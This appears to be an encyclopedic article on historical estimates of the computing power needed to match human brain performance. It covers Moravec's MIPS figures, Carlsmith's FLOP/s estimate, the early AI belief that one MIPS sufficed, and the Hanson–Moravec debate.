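# How much computing power it takes to match human performance: estimates in MIPS and TRIPS, and the assumption that seeing and moving set the requirement

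## What is being estimated, and in what units

Human-equivalent computing means the speed and memory a computer would need to perform as well as a human brain, given the right program. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and neuroscience have tried to estimate it since the 1950s. Many people in early AI thought that a machine executing one million instructions per second was already fast enough. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University, thought such machines were about a million times too slow, and he later raised his estimate twice. The two views explain the slow progress of early AI differently, either by a lack of ideas or by computers too slow for any program to match human performance.

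*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates ranging from 10¹² (a trillion) to 10²⁸ operations per second. The estimates differ partly because of ignorance about the brain, but also because authors have used the same words to ask different questions and have counted in units that convert only roughly.

### Instructions, MIPS and FLOP/s

A computer runs a program as a long series of instructions, each a very small step. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), gives the examples of adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result at a given place in memory. MIPS stands for million instructions per second and TRIPS for trillion instructions per second, so 1 TRIPS equals one million MIPS. Most authors use MIPS even for very large figures.

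Since about 2008, most estimates have instead used floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is a string of digits scaled by a power, as in scientific notation, and one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed study of the subject and uses FLOP/s throughout.

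One machine can serve to show the conversions. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh G5 computers into a supercomputer for about six million dollars. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, puts its benchmark speed at a little over 10 trillion operations per second. That makes 10 TRIPS, or 10 million MIPS, or 10¹³ instructions per second. To the nearest power of ten it also makes 10¹³ FLOP/s. (Supercomputer builders usually test their machines with Linpack, a benchmark that counts floating-point operations, so the FLOP/s figure is probably the measured one and the MIPS figure the inference.)

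Converting between instructions and floating-point operations is the unreliable step. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute study of what it would take to copy a brain in software. Across several decades of computers, speeds in the two units rose together fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79 between their logarithms, but the ratio between the units varied from machine to machine by a factor of at least 100. Moravec's lowest and highest estimates of human-equivalent computing, made over 25 years, also differ by a factor of 100. Comparing an old figure in MIPS with a newer one in FLOP/s can therefore introduce an error as large as the full range of his estimates.

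### Why MIPS is a loose measure

Even among ordinary computers, a MIPS rating depends on the program being run, because additions, moves and loads from memory take different amounts of time and the rating is a weighted average over some mixture of them. It also depends on the chip's design. A reduced instruction set (RISC) chip breaks the work into many simple instructions, while a complex instruction set (CISC) chip does more with each one, so the two can finish the same job in the same time and have quite different ratings.

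Jerry Richardson defended the unit within limits in *MIPS* (1987), a report that the MITRE Corporation prepared for NASA. He compared it to a racing car's horsepower, which is worth knowing but does not show how the car steers or how it would perform in the Indianapolis 500. He found that published MIPS ratings tracked tested performance well when the computers had similar designs and workloads, and he warned against using them to compare dissimilar machines.

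In the 1998 *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Sandberg objected that MIPS is very sensitive to the benchmark and the architecture, and may give no useful information about systems as different as a computer and a brain. He still accepted the unit because he had nothing better, and because an order-of-magnitude estimate can tolerate some error in its unit. Moravec replied that he used MIPS as a common notation and took his figures for recent machines from standard test suites, which test calculation, memory and cache together. He counted one point on the SPEC92 suite as 1 MIPS, one point on SPEC95 as 40 MIPS and one point on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. He said the results usually agreed to better than a factor of two.

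That answer works well for desktop computers of the 1990s running ordinary programs, but less well for the machines that come up most often in arguments about brains, which tend to have many processors or to do only one job. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but slow communication between them limited him to about 40 effective MIPS, no more than two of the workstations on his desk would have given him. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was built for one job. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rates it at 3 million MIPS when its special chips are working on chess, but at only a thousand MIPS for anything else.

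The same work puts the general-purpose calculating ability of a human being below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, which is plausible to anyone who has added two 10-digit numbers on paper. A rating of 100 million MIPS for the brain is the speed of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate what the brain does. Since people calculate so slowly, the rating cannot be a count of arithmetic steps inside the brain.

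### Four questions under one name

One way to compare computers with the brain is to estimate a speed that is enough to perform as well as a person. Moravec sought something like this, and Carlsmith defines it precisely as a number of FLOP/s with which a computer could do any task that a human brain can do. One of his sample tasks is to read a description of a hard software problem and produce working code within an hour. He considers only inputs and outputs, so the computer need not be conscious, and where a task needs a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and the right software, though he says the software may be very hard to create.

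It is harder to find the least speed that would do, and Carlsmith explains why with a bridge. Suppose that someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. One old bridge already stands there. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but it gives no hint of how few a better engineer could manage with. In the same way, the brain can show that some amount of computing suffices without showing that so much is necessary. If a program one day matched people on a far smaller machine, an estimate of what is enough would still be true, merely generous. (Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible. If he is right, the two numbers lie closer together. Carlsmith did not pursue the point.)

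Copying the brain's own workings usually takes more computing power than matching its performance, and the amount depends on how much detail the copy must keep. The Future of Humanity Institute study gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simplified neurons, 10²² for a model that follows the electrical state of each small section of each neuron, and 10⁴³ for one that follows individual molecules. There is no agreement on how much detail is enough. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates the power needed to match the brain's performance, not to copy it. His total works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he says is probably too little to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time without imitating individual neurons.

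A modern AI system acquires its abilities by processing many examples, and the computation this training takes is measured as a total number of operations (FLOP), whereas the computing power needed to run the finished system is a rate (FLOP/s). Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do that training in under three hours, while a 1-MIPS machine, at one operation per instruction, would take some 300,000 years. In 1998 Moravec predicted a division between training and use, with large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, doing the learning once and then passing copies of the result to every robot. An estimate of the computing power needed to run the equivalent of a brain therefore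 does not include the computation needed to train it.

### Why memory comes into it

Speed is of little use to a computer that cannot hold its data or fetch it in time, because the arithmetic units then sit idle. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons) on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program recalculated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days.

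Moravec proposed a rule of thumb of one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. At that ratio a computer takes about a second to scan its entire memory, which suits a machine that interacts with people. He illustrated the rule with the early Macintoshes, which all ran at half a MIPS. The original had an eighth of a megabyte and felt fast but could only run small programs. The version with half a megabyte was comfortable, the one with a full megabyte verged on slow, and the last model, with four megabytes, was intolerably slow.

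Moravec then applied the rule to the brain. If its 100 trillion synapses store one byte each, it holds 100 million megabytes, which matches his 100 million MIPS. The match depends on the figure of one byte per synapse, which was a guess. The theoretical work that the Future of Humanity Institute study reviews points to between 0.25 and 5 bits per synapse, rather than the 8 bits in a byte. That would make the brain's memory about 1.6 to 32 times smaller than Moravec's figure.

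### The brain in numbers

Most estimates start from a few anatomical counts. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly through branching extensions called dendrites, and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of that change is the weight of the synapse. Weights change with use, so most authors look for memory in the synapses.

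Older estimates use 100 billion neurons, a round number that became common in the literature around 1991 without any clear study behind it. The usual figure today is 86 billion, from a 2009 count of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely argues that four brains are too few to support such a precise figure. He calculates that the data fit any average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five female brains, by the same method, points to between 61 and 73 billion. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for computing estimates, since the extremes differ by less than a factor of two.

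The number of synapses matters more, because many estimates multiply by it, and it is less certain. A 2022 review, *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, gives about 100 trillion spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The true number of synapses may be several times higher. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would fit into 150 cubic centimetres, a fraction of the cortex's volume. Published estimates of the computing required use synapse counts from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

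Average firing rates are even less certain. Some authors assume 5 to 10 spikes per second and others assume 100, and Carlsmith thinks many of these rates are too high.

Two parts of the brain recur in these estimates because they do work that computer vision programs also do. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons. It detects edges and movement in the image and sends the results through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. The visual cortex, at the back of the head, analyses the image further. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) estimated that it has ten billion neurons. That now looks too high, since *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts the whole cerebral cortex at about 16 billion.

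### The main estimates

The table gives the main estimates in common units. Each is the computing speed sufficient to run a system as capable as a person, excluding the computing needed to train it. Carlsmith's entry is his central estimate, though he considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Its MIPS and TRIPS equivalents count one floating-point operation as one instruction, so they are even rougher than the other figures.

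| Estimate | MIPS | TRIPS | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-MIPS view, common up to the 1980s | 1 | 0.000001 | 10⁶ |
| Moravec, 1970s | 1 million | 1 | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 million | 10 | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million | 100 | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | about 1 billion | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ (FLOP/s) |

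## 1950 to 1990: the belief that one MIPS was enough

The number in the one-MIPS view comes from Moravec, who opposed the view. The people he attributed it to seldom named a speed. They wrote that their computers were already fast enough, or nearly so, and that they lacked the right program.

### Who held the view

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (bits). Turing leaned toward the low end, and he believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes) to play the game well, "at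 any rate against a blind man". That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

As for speed, he thought that the machines of 1950 probably needed no improvement at all. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. The main problem was therefore programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate, he reckoned, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. (Working every day of the year, they would produce about 10⁹ digits, which is just enough to fill the store.)

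The thousandfold margin now looks much too small. Electronic parts were faster than nerve cells, but the brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, while a computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time. Turing had also left out seeing, which he thought took up most of the brain's storage. Moravec's later figure for the brain's memory was 100 million megabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is close to the top of the range Turing considered, though he preferred the lower end.

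McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) were more guarded in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

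John McCarthy, who later supervised Moravec's doctoral work at Stanford, still held this opinion half a century afterwards. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Thirty years before 2007, AI laboratories mostly worked on the PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at just under 1 MIPS. McCarthy gave no speed, and faster computers existed in 1977, so the figure of 1 MIPS is an interpretation of his words, though a natural one. Moravec recalled that McCarthy had made the same claim in many essays, joking that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. (McCarthy also commented directly on Moravec's first estimate, in 1976.)

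McCarthy based his opinion on a general argument. If people do better than computers at some task, or if a computer needs an enormous amount of computation to equal them, he argued, then the programmers have not understood the mechanisms that let the task be done with little computation. In chess, he said, programs made up for a missing mechanism by doing thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in Deep Blue's case. He expected that better understanding would one day give human-level chess programs that did far less. It is hard to see how a fast machine's success could count against this argument, since McCarthy would take its speed as a sign of ignorance. He could still be right, because a design that works does not show how little would have been enough, as in Carlsmith's example of the bridge.

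By 1990 at least, Marvin Minsky, who cofounded MIT's AI laboratory, did not hold the one-MIPS view. In GBH's *Interview with Marvin Minsky* (1990), he guessed that desktop machines would reach ten billion operations a second by 2000 or 2010, and said he would not be surprised if that were enough to do everything a human brain does. That is 10,000 MIPS, a thousandth of Moravec's 1988 estimate but ten thousand times more than 1 MIPS. He also took an interest in speed. The biographical note to his *Smart Machines* (1996) lists him as a cofounder of Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine.

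Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the other leading figures of early AI, are usually quoted for their optimism. American Heritage (2001) repeats Simon's promise from the 1960s that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. The promise gives a date but no computing speed, so someone who expected computers to become much faster could also have made it. In 1998 Moravec grouped Newell and Simon with McCarthy, but for a different mistake. He said they thought they could achieve full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought.

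In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) reports that the dominant opinion in the AI laboratories was that 1 MIPS, with the right program, was enough for any human skill. He was writing in retrospect, after thirty years of arguing the opposite, and he cites no survey or document for the claim. McCarthy's own words support it well for Stanford, but there is much less evidence for the other laboratories. The Dartmouth proposal suggests that some people held a weaker view, that speed might be a problem but was not the main one.

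### Why it was reasonable

The first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. At arithmetic, a 1-MIPS computer is more than a million times faster than a person. Anyone who thought of reasoning as a kind of calculation would have expected such a machine to be more than fast enough to reason.

The early programs seemed to confirm that one MIPS was enough. Arthur Samuel's checkers program ran on an IBM 704, a machine of less than 1 MIPS, and beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey. *A Jangling Noise of Words* (Eisenberg, 1966), published in *Harper's*, reported that a checkers program could regularly defeat its own programmer and that computers played mediocre chess, but that no existing computer could read an aunt's handwriting. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) described James Slagle's 1961 calculus program, which earned an A on an MIT exam using only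 about a hundred facts, most of them simple rules of algebra. In 1965 Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT used a couple of hundred tricks for handling words, such as guessing that "is" means "equals", to solve algebra problems written in ordinary English.

Programs like these needed good rules much more than speed. So, up to a point, did programs that played games. In the GBH interview Minsky explained that a chess player typically has about 30 possible moves and the opponent about 30 replies, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities after two moves, a million after four and a billion after six. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position for ordinary chess programs, a 1-MIPS computer would take six months to look at a billion positions, and a machine ten times as fast would take more than two weeks. So researchers looked for ways to discard unpromising moves early, and Minsky remembered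 about ten years of steady discoveries of this kind.

By the 1970s, reasoning and game-playing programs performed at what Moravec calls modest human levels, and he grants that one could still defend the view that one MIPS was enough.

### Why people in vision and robotics disagreed

In the 1960s, however, researchers who connected cameras to computers found that their machines took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black tabletop, and often failed. Even with the best programs, a single image filled the memory of a 1-MIPS computer. Scanning the image took seconds and serious analysis took hours, while human vision does far more elaborate work many times a second.

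One can roughly estimate the gap without knowing anything about the brain. If a 1-MIPS computer takes an hour to analyse an image, doing so in a tenth of a second would require 36,000 MIPS, and the result would still be much poorer than what a person sees. Moravec reached this conclusion in the early 1970s, when he was trying to get a PDP-10 to do simple stereo vision, which compares two views of a scene to work out distances.

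He later argued that arithmetic had misled his colleagues because people are so bad at it. Tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems process only about one digit a second, because they did not evolve for the task. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform a 1-MIPS computer by a factor of a million. The contest with the clerks had therefore compared the computer's best skill with one of the brain's worst. This argument explains how the one-MIPS view could have been an illusion, but it does not show how much computing vision needs, because the rewired brain is imaginary and its figures are assumptions.

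Minsky had similar trouble with vision at MIT but drew a different conclusion. A block looks different from every side, shadows fall on it, and an edge disappears when the two faces that meet there are equally bright. One program would find three blocks out of ten and another would find five, but not the same ones. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for one very good vision program and build a system that chose among ten fairly good ones. His proposal concerned how to organise programs rather than how fast they ran, although running ten programs instead of one would also multiply the computing required.

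Minsky gave a similar explanation in 1982 for why a program could do college calculus nearly a decade before a robot could handle children's blocks. An expert can sometimes get by with narrow knowledge, but a child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of shapes, support, balance and much else. Moravec and Minsky were looking at much the same failures. The failures alone could not settle which of them was right, because a robot may fail to find a block either because its computer is too slow or because its program is poor.

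### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Running the same programs on much faster computers would have helped to decide the matter. For most of AI this did not happen until the 1990s. Moravec has reconstructed the history from the machines that AI laboratories typically used:

| Period | Typical machine | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
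| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | a million dollars | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price of 1 MIPS fell more than a thousandfold, and nearly all of the saving went into cheaper machines. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart by Moravec, shows chess as the major visible exception. Computer companies lent their most powerful machines to play it because the game was prestigious. The companies were testing some of these supercomputers before shipping them to weapons laboratories.

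Moravec mainly blames a lack of money. Around 1960, the Cold War made even an idea as outlandish as artificial intelligence seem worth a large investment, and AI programs ran on some of the biggest computers of the day. By the 1970s the promise had faded, military support had shrunk, and AI laboratories made do with ageing equipment while the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. The 1.5-MIPS machine that Stanford's AI laboratory got in the late 1970s was a gift from the manufacturer. Supercomputers were also hard to justify for robotics, because a computer that steered a vehicle could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

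Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but there were now many more research groups, and they bought more computers instead of faster ones. Each department got its own machine, then each project, and finally each researcher, so people no longer had to wait their turn on a shared computer. By 1990 everyone had one, and a 1-MIPS machine cost so little that there was hardly any reason to buy something cheaper. After that, researchers used falling prices to get faster machines, and the power available to a single AI program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

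Some groups tried to escape the limit by building special computers for vision. According to Moravec, it always took about five years to make the hardware and software usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. He considered the Connection Machine an especially big example. Several AI laboratories received one free. The machine's slow communication held back his mapping program, which had to line up two separate grids of data repeatedly in new positions. He says other users had the same experience and the machines stood mostly idle. A later model had better connections, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars.

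In 1998 Moravec called the shortage of money a major reason for the flat period. He considered the one-MIPS belief of "McCarthy and others" a minor reason, although he thought they had passed the belief on to generations of students. If he is right about the money, AI laboratories in the 1970s could not have bought much more computing even if everyone in them had agreed with him that one MIPS was too little. The belief may have mattered more in the 1980s, when groups could choose between many small machines and a few large ones.

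### Hanson's objections

Moravec argued in a 1998 article that AI had stood still for thirty years because its computers had, and that it would now move quickly. In the published commentary on the article, the economist Robin Hanson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whose computer mattered. If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, Hanson argued, then firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would speed it up greatly. If it depends on the fastest machine that any AI researcher can use, then Moravec's figures for typical machines are irrelevant, and Moravec needed to show how fast the fastest machines were between 1960 and 1990.

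Moravec answered that only a few exceptional areas had had access to supercomputers, and he cited his trouble with the Connection Machine as evidence that the apparent exceptions gave little usable power. His attempt dates from 1992, so it is only indirect evidence about the years before 1990. On pooling equipment, he calculated that giving the machines of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have left each remaining site with a hundred times as much computing power, an advantage of about seven years at one doubling a year. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that this still favours the plan, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

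A few days later Moravec worked out a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation, which delivers 100 MIPS in the first year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more, and the cost of computing halves every year. A million is about twenty doublings, so a thousand researchers with one workstation each have to wait until year 20. He then dismissed some of them and divided the computers' budget among those who remained:

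| Researchers kept | Computing for each | Year the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation's worth | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

In the model, the salaries of the dismissed researchers go unspent. Adding them to the computer budget would at most double it, and each doubling saves one year, so the dates would come at most a year earlier. Dismissing 99% of the field therefore saves six or seven years out of twenty, and only if the remaining ten people can make every discovery that a thousand would have made.

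Moravec did not believe they could. He thought AI research worked by trial and error, with many contributions depending on luck, and luck depending on "having enough lottery tickets". This reply is sensible, but it weakens his account of the flat period. If the number of people trying things matters that much, the 1980s policy of giving every researcher a small computer may have been a good use of the money. Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without an estimate of how many trials AI would take and how their rate depended on both researchers and machines. He noted that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

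His other objection was that Moravec's evidence that faster computers had brought progress came from chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought the work needed too much computing. They had chosen problems where they expected success to depend on how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge that someone had to put in. Progress in chess therefore could not show that they were wrong about their own subjects.

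Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, also noted in the same commentary that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but had achieved little. He accepted that AI needed speed but thought that machines also needed the right structure. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's. By his estimate, the computers used for AI had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. The comparison makes it plausible that speed was necessary, which Duch had already accepted.

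Moravec told Hanson that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but maintained that under the conditions of 1998 computer power determined the pace of progress. He added that larger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

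## 1974 to 1978: the first estimate, a millionfold gap

Moravec recalled in 2004 that he first wrote up an estimate of the brain's computing power in 1974, as a student at Stanford. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) set out the full argument. Moravec calculated that the PDP-10 was about a million times less powerful than a human brain, and he blamed the gap for much of AI's disappointing progress. He reached the figure in two ways. He made a functional estimate, based on what a program would need to do the job of one part of the brain, the visual system. He also made a mechanistic estimate, based on the number of components in the brain and what they do.

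### Pricing the visual system

The functional estimate starts from the million fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec treated the eye's output as a picture of a million pixels and assumed that the eye handles ten such pictures a second. Researchers had found that layers of neurons near the retina perform simple operations on each small patch of the image, such as picking out edges, curves or movement. Moravec assumed that each layer of the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and he wrote that the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. Each picture would then undergo a thousand operations, so the visual system would carry out 10,000 a second, each covering a million pixels.

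For the computer he took one typical operation, which subtracts from each pixel the average of its surroundings and so leaves the fine detail. A carefully hand-written program needed at least 10 seconds to do this on a PDP-10 for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about 16 times as many, so one operation would take 160 seconds. The visual system was therefore faster by a factor of

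10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1,600,000.

Moravec then lowered the estimate by "an order of magnitude" because a general-purpose computer can skip operations where they are not needed. He rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

The computer's side of this calculation has held up well. At one instruction per microsecond, 160 seconds for a million pixels is 160 instructions per pixel, and in 1998 Moravec still estimated that detecting one edge or movement takes about 100. The thousand operations are much more doubtful. Moravec's 1998 figure for the thickness of the retina is half a millimetre. Even if the retina performs ten operations in that depth, a thousand would need five centimetres, and the cortex is only a few millimetres thick. Signals pass through several areas of visual cortex in turn, but they would have to cross about twenty to go through a thousand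 operations.

### Counting switches

For the whole brain, Moravec wanted a measure that applied equally to nerve cells and computers. He noticed that things which compute a great deal change state in complicated and unexpected ways, while a stationary rock, which hardly computes at all, is highly predictable. Information theory measures unexpectedness in bits. An event with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit, an event with four yields two, and an event with N yields log₂ N. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states and takes t seconds to do so, its compute power is

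CP = log₂ N / t bits per second.

When the outcomes are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p contributes −p log₂ p divided by the time that change takes, and the total is smaller. Moravec also defined compute energy, which is the same quantity without the division by time, and compared the two to the power and energy of a battery. A computer's memory limits its compute energy.

In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute any of 2⁵ instructions, using any of 2⁴ accumulators (fast storage cells in the processor) and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. The exponents add up to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. This overstates the machine's compute power, because it counts the same instructions in a different order as a different outcome, and the order often makes no difference. Moravec calculated the extreme case, in which order never matters. A million instructions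 can be arranged in 1,000,000! ways, and subtracting the logarithm of that number, 18.5 million bits, leaves 8.5 million. A disk would add less than a million more. He concluded that the machine's compute power was at most 10⁷ bits per second. Sharing the machine left each user about a tenth of that, and a slow programming language could waste 99% of each user's share.

Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. Such a brain can reach any of 2 to the power of 40 billion states in a millisecond. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion bits, and dividing by one millisecond gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second. That is 4 million times the PDP-10's maximum, which he rounded to "about a million times".

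A million machines of 1 MIPS each would execute 10¹² instructions per second, or 1 TRIPS. Moravec did not make this conversion in the 1976 essay, but he later remembered the result as about a trillion operations per second. The estimates behind this round figure vary considerably. The functional estimate, which covers only vision, is 1.6 TRIPS before the discount and 0.1 TRIPS after it. The mechanistic estimate is 4 TRIPS for the whole brain.

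These figures are more consistent than they look. Moravec also wrote that vision with a proper image requires about a billion neurons. At a thousand bits per second each, they supply 10¹² bits per second, which is 100,000 times the PDP-10's rate and matches his discounted figure for vision. But he gave no calculation for the tenfold discount, so the match is only weak evidence that the figures are consistent.

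### Testing the assumptions

Moravec called his assumptions about the brain "not unassailable". He assumed that neurons and their connections do the computing, rather than some more compact chemical code, and that the brain uses its neurons fairly efficiently. To support the second assumption, he pointed to the clever wiring researchers had found in sea slugs and locusts, and to the food needed to sustain neurons that do nothing useful. His figure of 40 billion neurons is about half the usual modern count, which makes little difference here.

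Moravec's assumption that every neuron could change state every millisecond matters more. Real neurons are silent most of the time, which makes them more predictable. If each fires ten times a second on average, or in one millisecond out of a hundred, his formula for unequal probabilities gives 0.08 bits per neuron per millisecond instead of 1, and the brain's total falls to about 3 × 10¹² bits per second. At one spike per second, the total falls to about 5 × 10¹¹, roughly 50,000 times the PDP-10. It would be lower still if neurons tend to fire together.

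Treating neurons as on-off switches makes the estimate too low, by an amount that is harder to calculate. A neuron combines signals from a thousand or more synapses before it fires, and the measure doesn't count that work. A program could easily need thousands of instructions to decide whether one neuron should fire.

The comparison is also lopsided, as Moravec himself pointed out, because he counted individual switchings in the brain but whole instructions in the computer. If a PDP-10 contained 100,000 devices that could each switch in a tenth of a microsecond, and someone rewired them for every new task, its compute power could reach 10¹² bits per second. The brain would then be ahead by a factor of only 40. Moravec used the larger gap because rewiring a machine for each task takes far longer than writing a program. That is a fair reason to compare the brain with a programmable computer,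 but it doesn't establish how many computer instructions are equivalent to a given number of neural switchings.

Another difficulty with measuring computing by unpredictability is that a source of random noise would get a high score without computing anything. A computer running a known program on known data would score zero, because every step follows from the last. Moravec avoided the zero score by counting all the instructions the machine might execute. He accepted that, by this criterion, the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder". For example, an adult learns nothing new from a display that counts 1, 2, 3, 4, but a small child might.

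By 1998 he had given up counting switches in the brain. In the exchange with Hanson and Sandberg, he said that how much useful computation a system's switching produces depends greatly on its structure, and that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". The measure did prove useful for ranking old computers, whose designs are better documented than the brain's. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), a study of computer prices, the Yale economist William Nordhaus used a later version of it to compare machines back to the 1940s.

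### "With enough power anything will fly"

The estimate was part of Moravec's wider argument about how to do research. He reasoned that intelligence could not be extremely hard to produce, because he thought it had evolved separately in octopuses, crows and mammals. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Flying is very difficult with too little power for the weight, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered aircraft, but with enough power even a roofing shingle will fly. Engineers learned most of their aerodynamics after they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment with.

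Moravec compared AI researchers to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. He wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which existing machines were too slow to run. Researchers therefore looked for methods that needed less computing, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. With faster machines, they could try rival schemes and improve the ones that worked. Better programs would also help write the next generation of programs, which would speed up progress.

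Moravec ended with a section called "Bombast", which describes opinion in the field at the time. In the early days of AI, he wrote, many people had suspected that their machines were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. When results remained sparse, they stopped discussing the problem, partly because doing so might make AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also blamed snobbery among influential researchers, who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover, and looked down on the idea that it was mainly engineering. He asked where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had spent their time looking for the universal laws of rocket construction.

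The analogy with flight assumes that someone already has a shingle, a crude design that needs only more power to work. The main dispute with McCarthy came to be over whether AI had any such designs in 1976.

### The price of a million computers

Moravec expected the missing power to become affordable quickly. A transistor cost about $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, and he estimated that prices generally fell tenfold every five years, counting improvements in speed and reliability. He thought microprocessor prices would soon fall faster because the chips were entering a mass market for use in cars, televisions and washing machines. He forecast a hundredfold fall in the next five years and the usual tenfold fall in the five after that, a thousandfold altogether.

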